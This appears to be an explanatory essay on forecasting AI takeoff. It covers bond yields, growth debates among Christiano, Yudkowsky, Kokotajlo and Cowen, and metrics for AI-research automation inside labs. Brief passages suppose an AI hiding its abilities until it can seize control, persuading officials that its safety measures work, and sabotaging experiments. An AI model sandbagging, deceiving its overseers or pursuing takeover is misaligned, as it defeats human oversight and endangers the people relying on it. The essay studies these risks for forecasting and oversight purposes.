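American 30-year real rates averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors didn't assign a high probability to either explosive growth or extinction within 30 to 50 years. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the rate had reached 2.75% by March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He still considered it within the historical norm and far from what widespread belief in an imminent takeoff would produce.

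This evidence is much stronger against a probable takeoff than against a possible one. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that growth will average 10% a year for the next 30 years and a 90% chance that it will average 2%. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, the 30-year real rate would be about 3.3%, compared with 3% if 2% growth were certain. The difference is small because bonds are most valuable in futures where people are relatively poor, so those futures largely determine the price. If the chance of 10% growth were 50%, the rate would be about 5%.

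Even if a bond would be completely worthless in the 10% of futures with a takeoff or extinction, the 30-year rate would rise by only about 0.35 percentage points, provided nothing else changed. Ordinary changes in inflation policy or government borrowing can easily move the rate by more than that. So investors could take a one-in-ten chance of a takeoff quite seriously without anyone being able to detect it from the interest rate.

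A mild acceleration is also hard to detect. Halperin says that 5% growth would be astounding, since it would exceed US growth in the late 1990s, but hard to infer from interest rates. Rates had already risen by 3 to 4 percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because central banks were fighting inflation.

Interest rates also depend on when investors expect a takeoff. If they were certain that growth would stay at 2% for 20 years and then rise to 10%, the 10-year rate would still be 3%, while the 30-year rate would be about 5.7%. Such a gap between short- and long-term rates could show roughly when investors expected growth to speed up. But investors also demand higher rates on long bonds for other reasons, including uncertainty about future interest rates, so a gap alone wouldn't show that they expected a takeoff.

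### Bond yields around AI releases

If news about AI changes what investors expect, interest rates should move when companies release better models. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked for this effect in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* The first version of their paper covered releases in 2023 and 2024. A version from July 2026 covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released models.

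Around the release of AI models, yields on long-term American government bonds, which are the returns investors get at the current price, fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some people had early access to the models.

To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeatedly picked random dates from the same years and measured how yields moved around them. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side, falls as large as those around the actual releases were rare, with a p-value of about 4% after correcting for testing many bonds. With 30 days on each side, the p-value was 13%. A different test that made no assumption about the timing of releases gave weaker results. More than half of the releases were also in 2025 and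 their windows overlap, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of releases.

The pattern became clearer when Andrews and Farboodi separated releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner from those that made them expect it later. They measured these changes using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the expected date closer, with corrected p-values of 0.7% and 4% for the two windows, but didn't move clearly around the other 13. The result held up reasonably well when they removed individual releases or controlled for other economic news.

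Under the rule r = ρ + θg, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. The falls are too large for either explanation to be convincing. If slower growth were the explanation and θ were 2, each release would have had to lower expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points over all 30 releases. It would be odd for investors to become that pessimistic because AI was getting better. If the explanation were a lower chance of an extreme outcome, that annual chance would have had to fall by 2.9 points in three years, so it must have started at 2.9% or more. A chance that high would by itself have pushed real interest rates well above their level of 1.6% at the end of 2022.

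Several economists have suggested better explanations for falling bond yields. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Caleb Maresca argues that the gains from AI may go mostly to people who own shares. People who hold mainly safe bonds could become poorer and want to save more, even as the economy boomed. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe bonds falls almost to zero. AI might also make wealthy people wealthier, and they might save most of the gain, some of it in government bonds. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron question the view that falling yields mean lower growth expectations. They argue that faster growth would make American government bonds safer by making it easier for the government to pay its debts. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, because the price of insurance against a government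 default barely reacted.

In 2023, Chow and colleagues thought inequality would weaken the effect on interest rates without removing it. Rich investors count for more in financial markets, and if they expected to become much richer, they would want to spend more now. Chow and colleagues therefore disagree with Maresca about who sets the price of safe bonds. If the price is set mainly by people who will miss out on the gains, low interest rates are compatible with a takeoff.

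*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only the developer can run, and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Investors may care as much about who profits from AI as about how good it is. That would fit an explanation based on the distribution of wealth, but the two kinds of release also differ in other ways.

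Andrews and Farboodi's result makes it likely that investors see AI as important for the whole economy and not just for technology companies. It also weakens the argument that low interest rates prove investors don't expect a takeoff, though it doesn't show that they do expect one.

### Borrowing and mistaken investors

Even a large rise in interest rates would be ambiguous, because companies borrowing heavily to build data centres could push rates up without any self-improvement. In his interview, Halperin mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion and thought that borrowing by AI companies was probably already raising rates. The Stanford lab's change from neutral to mild evidence between May and July could easily reflect borrowing by AI companies or governments, or monetary policy.

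Andrews and Farboodi's results don't contradict this. If borrowing were the main influence on yields, good news about AI should have raised them, since companies would want to build more. Something else evidently had a stronger effect than borrowing around release dates. But their method detects movements over a few weeks, while companies decide on data centres over months or years.

The size of any rise in real interest rates could help separate the explanations. Borrowing for an investment boom might raise real rates by a percentage point or two, whereas a firm expectation of 10% growth should raise them by about eight points if θ is 1. Companies would also stop borrowing for projects that couldn't earn more than the interest, which limits how far an ordinary boom can push rates up. So a real rate of 10% would be good evidence that investors expected something extraordinary, but the current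 rate is easy to explain without such an expectation.

Investors may also be wrong. Chow and colleagues argued that if a takeoff was close, investors were badly mispricing government bonds, and anyone who recognized this could make money by betting that interest rates would rise. They estimated that the mispricing would amount to at least $1 trillion in the American government bond market alone.

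Markets usually correct mistakes because traders profit from them. Failing to anticipate a takeoff would be an unusually hard mistake to profit from, so it isn't clear that enough people would bet on one. Someone who expects extinction gains nothing from being right, and someone who expects enormous wealth for everyone has little need for the winnings. The bet pays off in useful money only if other investors change their minds well before the takeoff, and anyone who makes it too early may lose money for years.

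Halperin gives considerable weight to the market's judgement. He thinks the next few years might resemble the late 1990s, with a surge in growth and AI companies expanding very fast, and that a much larger acceleration could come decades later. In that case, the enthusiasm in San Francisco and the calm among bond investors would both be partly justified.

### Why share prices are a poor signal

High share prices for AI companies don't by themselves show that investors expect a takeoff. A company can be worth a lot because investors expect it to take business from its rivals, even if the economy as a whole grows no faster. Extinction would make shares worthless, so rising fear of it would lower share prices and could cancel out the effect of rising hopes.

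Faster growth doesn't necessarily raise share prices either. In a simple formula that ignores the extra return investors demand for risk, a company's shares are worth its dividend divided by r − g, the real interest rate minus the growth rate of dividends. Suppose dividends grow as fast as the economy. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, then r − g is always 1%, and shares are worth 100 times their dividend whether growth is 2% or 10%. If θ is 2, shares are worth 33 times their dividend when growth is 2% but only 9 times when it is 10%, because investors who expect to be rich value the larger future dividends much less.

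Andrews and Farboodi also checked share prices around their 30 release dates. They looked at the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and at Nvidia, which makes the chips that many AI companies use. Neither responded clearly, even to releases that brought forward the expected date of general AI. The same releases moved the price of government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI.

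Investment could be a better guide to expectations, because companies lose money if they build too much. Andrews and Farboodi mention a 2026 study by Wachter and Wachter, who argue that large technology companies' spending, combined with industry forecasts, implies high expected GDP growth, though with great uncertainty. But a company might also build data centres because it fears losing customers to rivals, even if it expects the economy to grow only slightly faster.

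## Whether economic growth would speed up before or after powerful AI

People can use economic statistics as a warning of a takeoff only if the economy changes before AI becomes too powerful to control. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano argued that growth would speed up first. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects growth to look normal until almost the end. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the essay online for several hours but couldn't find a bet that would settle the matter in time to be useful.

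### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. World output now grows by about 3% a year, so even a slow takeoff would mean growth about six times as fast as today's.

The definition limits how abruptly growth can speed up. If growth follows a hyperbola, each doubling of output must take at least a quarter as long as the one before. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for times when world output broke this pattern. It found an apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. That supports Christiano, though estimates of output from so long ago are mostly guesses about population.

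His main reason is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one. Before anyone has AI that can double world output in a year, someone should have AI that can raise growth to perhaps 50% a year, and he expects the gap to be years rather than months. Investors would have a strong motive to build the weaker AI. If a company can raise the money for an AI that could take over the world, another company could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, built something slightly worse and made enormous profits.

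Christiano originally gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance, and Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) reports his estimate as about one in three. In a later forum comment he raised it to 40–50%, with almost all of that probability on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast. He gave less than 10% to a sudden jump from ordinary AI to AI that transforms the world.

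A simple model in the same comment shows why the boundary matters. It assumes that AI and people do interchangeable work, so world output is human output plus AI output. The table shows how fast world output grows in the years before it first doubles within a single year, if human output grows by 3% a year.

| Year | AI output triples every year | AI output grows eightfold every year |
|---|---|---|
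| Four years before | 6% | 3% |
| Three years before | 10% | 3% |
| Two years before | 23% | 5% |
| One year before | 52% | 17% |
| First one-year doubling | 100% | 100% |

With tripling each year, total output more than doubles in the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. With eightfold growth, output rises by only about 31% in that time, and the takeoff is fast. The takeoff changes from slow to fast at about 3.2-fold growth a year. AI improves steadily in both columns, but in the second it is too small a part of the economy to affect growth until the last year or two.

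Christiano expects a slower takeoff in the real economy than in this model because people and AI often produce more together than separately. AI that can do only part of a job still makes the people doing the rest more productive, so it would raise growth earlier. He thought this effect alone had perhaps a 30% chance of making the takeoff clearly slow, because AI will handle short tasks much earlier than long ones.

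### Yudkowsky's picture

Yudkowsky mainly expects the world economy to keep growing by about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. (Christiano pointed out that growth was closer to 3–4%.) He accepts that weaker AI will come first and that some of it will be impressive, but he doubts that governments will let it change much. He argues that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay is bureaucratic. He thinks a company close to building a world-ending AI might be able to use the same technology in a self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

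Christiano replied that AI could still improve factories, robots, solar panels and mining equipment. He thought some governments might block this, but it was unlikely that all of them would. Yudkowsky countered that every developed country rejects open borders, despite the economic gains, without any agreement among them.

An AI might also hide what it can do. If it wanted to take control and expected people to shut it down, it would have a reason to seem weaker than it was until it was ready to act. Some of its abilities would then never reach the economy, so economic growth would understate how capable AI had become.

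Yudkowsky also disputes that an almost-as-good AI would have almost as much effect. Chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work, but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies will be trying to make AI useful, so they should find any easy improvement of that kind early. Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight.

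Yudkowsky also compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, which behaves very differently when each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times the size of the last instead of 0.999 times. But a generation of neutrons lasts a fraction of a second. If a generation of AI took half a year, a loop only just past the threshold would take many years to make a visible difference, as in Burtsev's model. A sudden takeoff would therefore need a loop well past the threshold, much shorter generations, or both. Yudkowsky expects AI to shorten the generations, since a mind running a million times as fast as a human's could do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds. But such a mind would still have to wait for experiments and training runs.

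### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, objects to using GDP at all. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Better AI would bring about both that point and faster growth, but the two might require different AI abilities and arrive after different delays. Anyone who wants to use GDP as a warning has to explain why the two would happen at about the same time.

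He gives several reasons why the point of no return could come first:

- **Speed.** Faster world growth requires new products, tests and factories, and new firms have to compete with established ones. Political and military takeovers can be quicker. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
- **Cost.** New abilities usually appear first in expensive systems. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run couldn't replace ordinary workers, but it could be the power behind a political faction.
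- **Persuasion.** A dangerous AI might only have to convince officials that its safety measures worked and that its critics were paranoid. People who dismissed the risks could use weaker AI to win the same argument. AI propaganda might also damage public debate so badly that nobody could agree on safeguards.
- **Secrecy.** In a new cold war, governments might keep the best AI for themselves, so it would never reach the market.
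- **Destruction.** Causing a catastrophe may be easier than speeding up growth. Kokotajlo says that dozens of actors could already do the former, and none could do the latter.
- **Research tools.** AI might improve research so quickly that dangerous systems appeared before the economy had absorbed much weaker ones.

Kokotajlo also points to the European empires. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't speed up much until around 1850. In the comments, Christiano replied that Europe's growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% between 1500 and 1700. Both rates were high by earlier standards. Growth of 0.14% a year from 5000 BC to 1000 AD would have multiplied the world's population about 4,000-fold, but it actually grew perhaps 50-fold. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened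 his example. The exchange also gives a reason to watch the leading countries, where growth would probably speed up before the world average did.

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano's broader reply is that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier technologies. Companies could then deploy one generation widely and raise growth before a much better one arrived. This is plausible for software, but much less so for anything that needs a factory or a clinical trial.

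Kokotajlo would judge the speed of takeoff by what happens before the point of no return, rather than by GDP. He would consider a takeoff slower if smaller failures gave people a chance to learn, if many people were worried, if several different AI systems and developers were competing, and if the world had already changed a lot. GDP could be misleading in either direction. Growth might leap from 3% to 300% a year after a long period in which everyone could see AI improving. Or the first human-level AI might cost $10,000 per hour of thought. It could outmanoeuvre its opponents early on but be too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output would still double over four years before it doubled in one.

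Kokotajlo's list shows that growth need not speed up first, but not how likely each route is. He says the arguments aren't conclusive and that growth could speed up years before the point of no return.

### Progress that stays inside AI companies

Kokotajlo's reason about research tools is the one most relevant to self-improvement. Its core loop needs only narrow skills, such as making training code run faster, and a company can use such improvements immediately, without a regulator's approval. Drugs designed by an AI have to go through trials, and an AI that runs a warehouse needs robots. AI could therefore speed up AI research years before it did much for the rest of the economy.

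The entire acceleration in AI research might take less time than other firms need to adopt a new model. Christiano gave an example in which AI doubles the speed of AI research, doubles it again six months later and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, research would become infinitely fast within a year of the first doubling. If other firms took three years to make full use of a new model, GDP at the end of that year would mostly reflect models from two years before the first doubling. Bottlenecks would slow research long before it became infinitely fast, but even a much milder acceleration could be over before it showed up in GDP.

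Chips make the problem worse, because a company can use each chip either to serve customers or to do research. If AI research became much more productive, the company might move chips from serving customers to research. National accounts value in-house research at cost, but customers usually pay more than cost, so successful self-improvement could slightly reduce measured output.

Christiano doubts that AI could be good at research and useless elsewhere, because most uses of AI rely on the same technology. So far he has been largely right, since AI companies sell coding tools based on the models their own engineers use. But programmers can use a better coding model immediately, while hospitals and builders may take years to benefit from it.

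This may be why Kokotajlo now defines takeoff by a milestone inside AI companies. That milestone is the full automation of AI research, according to Rodriguez and Cox's write-up of a 2026 interview with him. Another forum post, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, suggests looking for measures that would have shown computers replacing typists, because GDP didn't show it.

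### Cowen's sluggish sectors

Yudkowsky expects that GDP will not reflect the approach of powerful AI. The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, also expects measured growth to stay low, but he thinks the economy itself will change slowly. He says he is as optimistic about the technology as the people building it.

Cowen's first reason is what economists call cost disease. As some industries become more productive, their products get cheaper, and people spend a larger share of their income on everything else. Much of that spending goes to education, health care and government, which he expects to be slow to use AI well.

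Suppose half of all work goes into things AI can help produce and half into things it can't, and people always want the two in the same proportions. If AI makes the first half ten times as productive, total output rises by about 82%. If AI makes it 10,000 times as productive, output still only doubles. If productivity in the first half rises by 30% a year, total output grows by about 13% in the first year, but after nine years it grows by less than 3% a year. By then, 91% of all work goes into the things AI can't help produce. In reality, people would buy more of whatever became cheaper, which would lessen the slowdown, and AI might eventually make the other work more productive too.

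Cowen adds that people will hold AI back even within a single project. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs would still depend on how quickly regulators approved them. In some kinds of work, the weakest member of a team determines the result, and he expects that member to be human. He thinks AI will spread faster than electricity did but guesses it will add only about half a percentage point to annual growth.

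Cowen says a half-point rise in annual growth would make the world very different within a few decades. But if growth rose from 2% to 2.5%, output after 30 years would be only about 16% higher than it would otherwise have been. With ordinary variation in growth, the rise would take about 64 years to become clear.

Cowen's argument could also support a late, sudden takeoff. *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a forum review of an essay on the same theme, discusses how rules and institutions can hold back growth even when the technology is good. The reviewer became more open to a discontinuous takeoff. If ordinary AI can't overcome those obstacles, growth will stay low until some AI can overcome them.

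### What growth would look like two years earlier

The table compares what each view implies for world growth two years before the decisive point, which is the start of the first one-year doubling for Christiano and the moment people lose control for Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo. The second row comes from the simple model in which AI output grows eightfold a year.

| View | World growth two years before | Could an investment boom explain it? |
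|---|---|---|
| Christiano's slow takeoff | Roughly 10–25% a year | No |
| Steady progress, but too fast for a slow takeoff | 3–5% | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | About normal | Yes |
| Kokotajlo | Possibly normal, possibly much higher | Only if growth is near normal |
| Cowen | About half a point above trend, with no decisive point | Yes |

An investment boom couldn't produce growth of 19% a year for long. Investment is about a quarter of world output, so it would have to rise by roughly three quarters in one year to add 19% to output by itself. The boom would also reduce other production by taking workers and materials from it.

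The takeoff Christiano describes would still look like an investment boom at first. In 2021 he expected AI companies to spend trillions of dollars on research and hardware, partly in the hope of future profits, before AI became powerful enough to end the world. An observer might see several years of heavy spending and normal growth before growth clearly sped up, though on his view this would happen while people could still respond.

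### The record since 2018

World output hasn't come close to doubling in four years, and by July 2026 American output and productivity growth were still within their normal ranges. All four views are consistent with this, so GDP data so far give little reason to prefer one over another.

AI itself has mostly developed the way Christiano described. He predicted that poor coding assistants would give way to slightly better ones and eventually speed up programming a great deal. If anything, he underestimated revenue growth. He guessed that Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI, might quickly reach annual revenue of less than $10 million and then double every year, but revenue at the leading AI companies has grown much faster than that since 2024. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have the right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two, so he deserves less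 credit for predicting what happened.

In one forum argument, AI revenue is evidence about how fast takeoff will be. Suppose people who expect a fast takeoff think AI revenue beforehand could peak anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, with each tenfold range equally likely. Revenue above $100 billion would rule out two thirds of those possibilities, which triples the odds of a slow takeoff relative to a fast one. By one estimate from 2026, AI companies' revenue had reached about 0.4% of American GDP, or roughly $120 billion a year. A critic objected that expecting a fast takeoff implies nothing about how much ordinary AI will earn. Translation alone was already a $60 billion industry, the critic argued, so nobody should have been surprised when AI revenue passed $1 billion. The objection seems right for small amounts, but it gets weaker as revenue approaches the trillions, because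 Yudkowsky described a fast takeoff starting in a world that AI hadn't already transformed.

Yudkowsky better predicted the pace of AI progress in mathematics. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16% (*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano 2022). AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Christiano had written that this result might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also warned that it would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in heavily funded areas, because few people had been investing in AI that proves theorems.

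The Olympiad medal also fits the argument about narrow capability. AI became very good at Olympiad problems, which have answers that people can check, while economic growth stayed normal.

AI has therefore improved fairly smoothly and made money along the way, as Christiano expected, but its abilities have grown much faster than its effect on GDP. If this continues, the takeoff could be fast by his definition without any sudden jump in AI itself. That depends largely on how soon revenue growth slows. In 2026, leading companies' revenue was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold, well above the 3.2-fold dividing line in the simple model. At that rate, $120 billion would become more than $60 trillion within three years, about half of current world output. Shortages of chips and electricity would almost certainly slow growth before then. If it fell to threefold while AI was still a small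 part of the economy, world output would have time to double over four years first.

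## What can be measured inside AI companies

If economic growth changes too late to serve as a warning, the next place to look is inside the AI companies, which know how many of their chips run experiments, how much of the research their own AI does and what the research produces. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 things companies could measure. Ten cover how much of the research AI does or how fast AI is improving. The other four concern only how well people oversee AI, such as how often AI tries to sabotage an experiment.

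The table compares what some of these measures, and others, would show in two cases. In the second, AI does little to speed up research, and models improve because the company buys more chips and data and hires more people.

| Measure | If AI is speeding up research | If only extra spending is | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of new code | Rises | Also rises | For some companies |
| Code per engineer | Rises | Also rises | For Anthropic |
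| Staff estimates of uplift | Rise | Probably also rise | Some surveys |
| Share of research tasks that AI leads | Rises | Also rises | For Anthropic |
| Share of research compute that runs AI | Rises | Changes little | Partly |
| Compute's share of research spending | Rises | Rises if chips outpace hiring | Outside estimates |
| Number of researchers | Rises or falls | Rises | Outside estimates |
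| Length of task AI can do | Grows faster | Also grows faster | For released models |
| Revenue | Grows faster | Also grows faster | Roughly |
| Research output for given staff and compute | Rises | Stays flat or falls | No |

Most of the measures rise whether self-improvement or ordinary investment made the model better, because a better model writes more code, handles longer tasks and earns more money.

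### Code

Code is easy to count, so companies often quote figures for it. Chan and colleagues cite a statement by Google's parent company that AI generates half of Google's new code. At Anthropic, the share has depended on which code people count. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined his claim and estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code that engineers added to the shared codebase. The share came closer to 90% only if the count included scripts that people ran once and threw away. Anthropic's later figure of more than 80% counts only code added to the shared codebase.

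A share also can't go above 100%. If AI's share of code rises from 80% to 90%, people's share halves, but the measure rises by only ten percentage points. Once AI writes nearly all the code, the measure is no longer useful.

Code per engineer has no such ceiling. At Anthropic it stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, while the company grew fast, and then rose eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Hiring and chips alone had not raised it before, so AI very likely caused the increase.

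The value of the extra code is much less clear. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and presumably nobody would have thought it worth four years of an engineer's time. When code takes less work to write, people use it for less valuable things. This is why Thomas Kwa's estimate of the gain in research, a little more than double, is so far below the eightfold increase in code. If 1% more code raises research output by a third of 1%, eight times the code only doubles output. If the effect is a fifth of 1%, output rises by about half.

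### Asking the staff

Companies can ask about research output more directly by surveying their staff. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI speeds up their own work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may not have become better at estimating their effect.

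Chan and colleagues note that people may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it. If AI takes over a task completely, researchers may also stop thinking of the task as part of their job and leave it out of their answers.

Even a perfectly accurate survey of how much AI helps each researcher wouldn't show how much faster AI was improving, because estimates of how this uplift affects overall progress differ widely. Anthropic estimated that uplift would have to be roughly 40-fold, about ten times what it observed, to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that about fivefold would be enough, if uplift means how much faster people work. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, a fourfold uplift would make progress about 30% faster on Anthropic's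 estimate and about 80% faster on Redwood's.

### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its compute. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the first measure in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research"). In July, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages and sorted them into categories. Claude studied how the company carried out the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude model rated the category on a scale from no AI involvement to no human involvement.

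In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude does most of the task while a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it completely on its own.

This is a better measure than code because it covers the whole of research, including the choice of experiments. But Claude did the rating, and if it overestimates its own contribution, using a second copy won't correct the mistake. A task can also count as led by AI without getting done any faster. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic has set no threshold at which these figures would trigger limits on automation, and that none of them measures whether staff still understand the research.

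OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June 2026, the company's AI agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. These figures measure the AI labour that went into OpenAI's research, not the results. The agents did very little high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

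OpenAI also reported a record number of experiments per researcher, but added that its compute had grown significantly. Ordinary investment would produce more experiments by adding more chips. Experiments per researcher for a fixed amount of compute would be more informative, provided the experiments didn't get smaller.

### Where the compute goes

Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the compute a company uses to run AI for its own research with the compute it uses to serve customers. If both triple, the company has probably just grown, but if research compute grows thirtyfold while customer compute triples, the company has changed how it does research. The comparison isn't perfect, since a company might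 move chips away from customers because demand was weak.

OpenAI reported a hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI. The rise is striking because growth in the company's total compute can't explain an increase in a share. But OpenAI didn't give the starting or final share. It must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100% now. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would mean that coding agents still used a trivial part of the research compute, whereas a rise from 0.5% to 50% would mean they used half of it. Even a rise to 50% would prove only that OpenAI had decided to invest heavily in AI labour.

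Companies can move compute between uses quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop. Tracking Astra alone would therefore have greatly overstated the decline in research. Anthropic's first compute figures separate safety from other research. About 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of July, according to 杨 in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*.

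Compute's share of all research spending is easier to calculate but more ambiguous. It should rise as AI replaces human labour, but it would also rise if the company trained bigger models, paid more for its chips or wasted them. Headcount is ambiguous too. Automation could eventually reduce the number of researchers, but until AI can do everything, each person directing it may become more valuable, and companies may hire more of them.

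Chan and colleagues also propose software that records how researchers spend their day. A shift from writing code to checking code written by AI would be strong evidence of automation, and extra chips wouldn't directly cause that shift. But the shift wouldn't show that the research was going faster, and staff might object to the surveillance.

### Task length and revenue

People outside the companies can use METR's time horizon to track the length of tasks that AI can complete. It used to double about every seven months. By June 2026 Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, and by November METR put it at about 3.6 months. The drop from seven months to 3.6 raises annual growth from about 3.3-fold to about tenfold.

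Progress in AI has sped up before for reasons other than self-improvement. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in the time horizon by 40% that October. At the time, Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so AI can hardly have been the main cause. Both changes came roughly when companies began to train models to reason at length using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. A new training method and the money to use it can evidently produce a sharp acceleration with very little help from AI. The faster growth of 2026 could have similar causes, and we can't rule them out by measuring the time horizon.

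Revenue growth has also sped up. Epoch AI (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August.

Part of this acceleration may come from adding the two companies' revenues together. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. Suppose one company has 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the other has 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

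Revenue also depends on prices, on how many chips are available to serve customers, and on how quickly businesses adopt existing models. Revenue matters for self-improvement mainly because it pays for the next round of chips and research.

### Research output for a given input

The more decisive test is whether a company gets more research out of the same staff and compute. Extra spending raises total research, but it shouldn't raise the amount per researcher and per chip. If anything, that amount should fall as discoveries get harder.

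To apply the test, a company needs to know how fast its research effort is growing. Cunningham and colleagues calculate this as the average growth in staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI, weighted by what the company spends on each. These weights make sense if the company spends its money well, so that another dollar would help research equally whether it went to staff, experiments or running AI. The share of spending that goes to running AI would then equal the percentage by which research effort rises when the company runs 1% more AI. If the company spends its money badly, the shares still reflect what its managers believe each input contributes.

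Suppose a company spends 30% of its research budget on staff, 60% on experiments and 10% on running AI. In one year it doubles its staff, triples its compute for experiments and runs ten times as much AI. Its research effort, calculated as the geometric average of these increases weighted by budget share, triples. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples when research effort does, spending explains a threefold gain in efficiency. A fivefold gain would leave a factor of about 1.7 unexplained. Better AI would be a good candidate explanation, because the calculation includes how much AI the company runs but not how good it is.

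The answer depends on how the company divides its spending. If the same company spent 60% on staff, 35% on experiments and 5% on AI, its effort would have grown only 2.5-fold, leaving a factor of two unexplained. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend running AI for research. For staff, they had to rely on estimates of total headcount, which includes many people who do no research.

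Total research spending could replace the shares, but only if it is adjusted for prices. If spending doubles while the average price of researchers and compute falls by 20%, the company can buy 2.5 times as much research effort. The price of compute has been falling quickly and wages haven't, so no standard price index fits. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to construct their own index and publish it with their spending totals.

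The output side is just as hard to measure from outside, because companies have disclosed little about the training compute of models released since 2024. A company could measure its own gain by training models with last year's methods and this year's on the same amount of compute. It would have to repeat the comparison at several scales, since some methods help only in large training runs. The result still wouldn't show whether people or AI found the better methods, so Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the share of technical advances that AI produced. Someone would have to judge how much credit AI deserves whenever it worked with people, but the company's own staff are in the best position to do that.

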